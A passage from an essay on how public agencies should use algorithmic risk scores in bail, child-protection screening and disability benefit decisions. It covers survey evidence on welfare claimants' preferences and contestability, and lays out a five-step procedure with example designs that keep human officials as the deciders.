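Average opinion can also hide the views of the people most affected. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain to weigh faster benefit decisions by AI against more wrongful refusals. In a representative US sample, people would give up about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy to get a decision a week sooner. Claimants were about six points less willing than others, on a 100-point scale, to let AI decide. In a separate US study, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did.

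Non-claimants in both countries overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, and in Britain they did so even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. Telling British participants that a claimant could ask a person to reconsider the decision did not significantly change their preferences. None of this was specifically about disability claims, and the six-point gap is not huge. Still, an agency that wants to trade accuracy for speed should ask claimants, because the general public seems to be a poor guide to what they want. Much of the public may not even know that AI is used in welfare benefits. Say (2025) reports in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* that only 18% of 3,513 UK residents were aware of it.

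### Contesting a decision and contesting its aims

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 responses to AI ethics principles proposed by the Australian government. One principle was that people should be able to challenge the use or output of an algorithm that affects them. The respondents disagreed about exactly what this "contestability" requires, but they agreed that it should protect individuals and wanted much the same processes as for challenging a human decision.

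Lyons and colleagues also describe several ideas from earlier research. In an appeal, a person argues that the decision was wrong, perhaps because it relied on a false wage record. "Recourse" assumes that the decision was correct and means telling people what they could change to get a different result, such as reducing their savings below a limit. "Contestability by design" means involving affected people while the system is being built and giving them the information and means to challenge its decisions later.

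Recourse may help someone who can meet a benefit's conditions, but a defendant can't undo the missed hearings that raised a risk score. An appeal can correct a disputed fact. Neither lets a family argue that the county should predict something other than a child's removal from home, which requires a way to challenge the use of the model itself, preferably before the county buys it.

Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, propose public discussion of algorithms when people disagree deeply and have no shared standard for settling the matter. They write "publics" because groups with different interests should not have to speak as one. Their example is the argument over how to measure fairness in COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. Officials may care most about its accuracy, while defendants may care more about how often it wrongly labels people high-risk. Shen and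 colleagues would have people discuss these conflicts openly and explain their views to each other, and agreement would be welcome but not necessary. Participants might write a policy proposal together instead of voting, and researchers could test whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

In the invented bail court in "Errors, thresholds and calibration", such a group could discuss whether to lower the threshold to 15%, which would mean supervising four people needlessly for each extra person supervised who would have missed a hearing. Participants don't need to know statistics to discuss this, and those who have lived under supervision can tell the others about the burdens it imposes. The legislature or court could then set the threshold and publish its reasons.

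Shen and colleagues offer an untested framework, and an agency could easily hold a discussion and ignore the outcome. The agency should say in advance which choices are open, including whether to use the model at all. It should also include people who have been through the process, because non-claimants guessed claimants' views badly. Even a good discussion can set only the general policy, so an official still has to decide whether a particular person deserves an exception.

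### A procedure for choosing

An agency can work through these five steps before it buys or builds anything.

1. **Name the dispute.** Ask officials, and people subject to the decision, what they would still disagree about if they all trusted the model's numbers. If the answer is "nothing", the dispute is about facts. Otherwise, find out who has the authority to choose the outcome or the weights, and get a decision from them. A supplier's default settings should not make that choice.

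2. **Ask whether anyone can observe a right answer.** If so, test officials and model against it. If outcomes are visible only for some people, as in bail, the agency needs a method that allows for the missing ones. If there is no right answer, a model can estimate a relevant fact but should not recommend a decision.

3. **Weigh the two kinds of error.** Write down how many errors of one kind would be an acceptable price for avoiding one of the other. If people can't agree on a number, check whether the choice of design changes anywhere in the range they propose. Often it won't.

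4. **Check reversibility and workload.** If a mistake is hard to undo, the check has to come before the decision takes effect. Count the minutes that officials have for each case, and reject any design that needs more.

5. **Pick an arrangement and a disagreement rule.** Compare the result with using no model and spending the same money on something else.

The following table gives starting points for the last step.

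| What the agency finds | Where to start |
|---|---|
| The dispute is about facts, the model is accurate, and mistakes are easy to undo | Let the model settle the clear cases, where the law allows it |
| Officials know important facts that the model lacks | Show a score without a recommendation, and let officials decide |
| One kind of error is much worse than the other | Have a second official check decisions that risk the worse error |
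| The law leaves the weighing of harms to the official | Let the model estimate risk only, and let the official's weighting stand |
| There is too little data, no acceptable outcome to predict, or no benefit in a test | Use no model |

An agency can also choose not to use a model, as Amsterdam did after its pilot. It could still improve its decisions by spending the money on longer interviews, better records or second readings of randomly chosen files. Officials given twice as much time might do at least as well as a model that beats them when they are rushed.

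### Three applications

The first four steps give roughly these answers in the three settings.

| | Bail | Child-protection screening | Disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dispute | How to weigh liberty against missed hearings and crime | Which outcome to predict | What work the claimant can do |
| Can anyone observe a right answer? | Only for people who go free | Seldom, though hospital records show some harm | Not directly, but a careful fresh decision with new medical evidence comes close |
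| Harm that is hard to undo | Time in jail, or a crime against a new victim | A serious injury, or the distress of a needless investigation | Months without an income |
| Time available | Often a few minutes | Enough for discussion, if the county has the staff | Enough to read a file, if caseloads allow |

#### Bail

The judge should decide first, without seeing the model's score. If the judge decides to release the defendant, that decision should be final. If the judge decides to jail someone whom the model rates as low-risk, a second judge should make a new decision the same day, also without seeing the score, and that decision should stand. The first judge can add to the file any fact the model lacks, such as a threat to a witness.

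If judges jailed people against the model's advice as often as in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, the court would need about one extra decision for every ten cases. The check applies only to jailing because needless jailing, unlike mistaken release, stays hidden. The check will also free some people who then miss court or commit a crime. A legislature that gives more weight to those harms might prefer that the check also cover releases against the model's advice.

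Nobody has tested this arrangement, so a court should start by sending a random half of the disputed cases to a second judge. If the score is poor at ranking local defendants, as it was in Dane County, the court should not use a model and should instead have a second judge review a random sample of the decisions to jail defendants.

Showing the score earlier would be justified if a local trial found that judges who saw it first made fewer of the mistakes the court cares about most. It would also be justified if a law explicitly stated how much risk is acceptable. A court could then present release as the default for people below that level, as Kentucky did, because elected representatives would have decided how much risk to accept.

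#### Child-protection screening

A team should see the score alongside the caller's report and decide together, with no default decision. If it wants to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores, or investigate one with one of the lowest, it should write a sentence explaining why. This is close to the Colorado procedure, which has the best evidence of any design for this setting, although its main result had borderline statistical significance. Requiring an investigation for every top score would probably have added little in Colorado.

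The dispute over which outcome to predict remains. Saxena and colleagues found that both caseworkers and their managers need to trust the outcome a tool is built to predict, and the families it affects have at least as much reason to care. The county should ask all three groups whether they accept the outcome before it builds a model. If they reject a child's removal from home as the outcome and the county has no better records, it should not use a score.

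Without a score, a county could still give the team a one-page timeline of earlier reports, investigations and services. If the Colorado score helped mainly by saving workers from piecing together a family's history, a timeline might do the same without predicting anything. The county could test the timeline against the score.

A county where one screener decides alone should be more cautious about using the score, because the Colorado result may depend on group discussion. In such a county, a second worker should decide afresh when the screener wants to dismiss a high-scoring report. If a larger trial found that the score did not reduce injuries, the county should stop using it.

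#### Disability claims

The examiner should decide from the file and the claimant's own account, without seeing a model's score. Software can then check the written decision for specific defects, as Insight does. Awards can go out at once. If the examiner refuses the claim and a model gives it a high chance of success on full review, a second examiner should decide it afresh before the refusal letter goes out, and should contact the claimant about any missing evidence.

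The agency should also recheck a random sample of the other refusals, because a model trained on the agency's past awards will tend to make the same mistakes as the agency. If the sample contains many mistakes, the agency should review every refusal until it has found the cause. It can stop the second readings if second examiners seldom change a result and careful rechecks show that they are right not to.

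Where the law allows it, a long backlog might justify letting the model approve the clearest claims on its own while officials recheck a sample. A wrong award costs money, but it does not leave a disabled person without an income, as a wrong refusal can. The agency should not use the backlog to justify automatic refusals. A quick refusal does not help someone who qualifies, and claimants in Dong and colleagues' surveys cared less about speed than other people did.

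This design assumes that people agree on the legal standard and dispute only whether the claimant meets it. If they disagree about how much weight to give pain that no scan can confirm, a model trained on past decisions will reproduce the weight those decisions gave it. The agency or legislature should settle the standard first, and examiners should then work without a model until they have decided enough claims under the new standard to train and test one.
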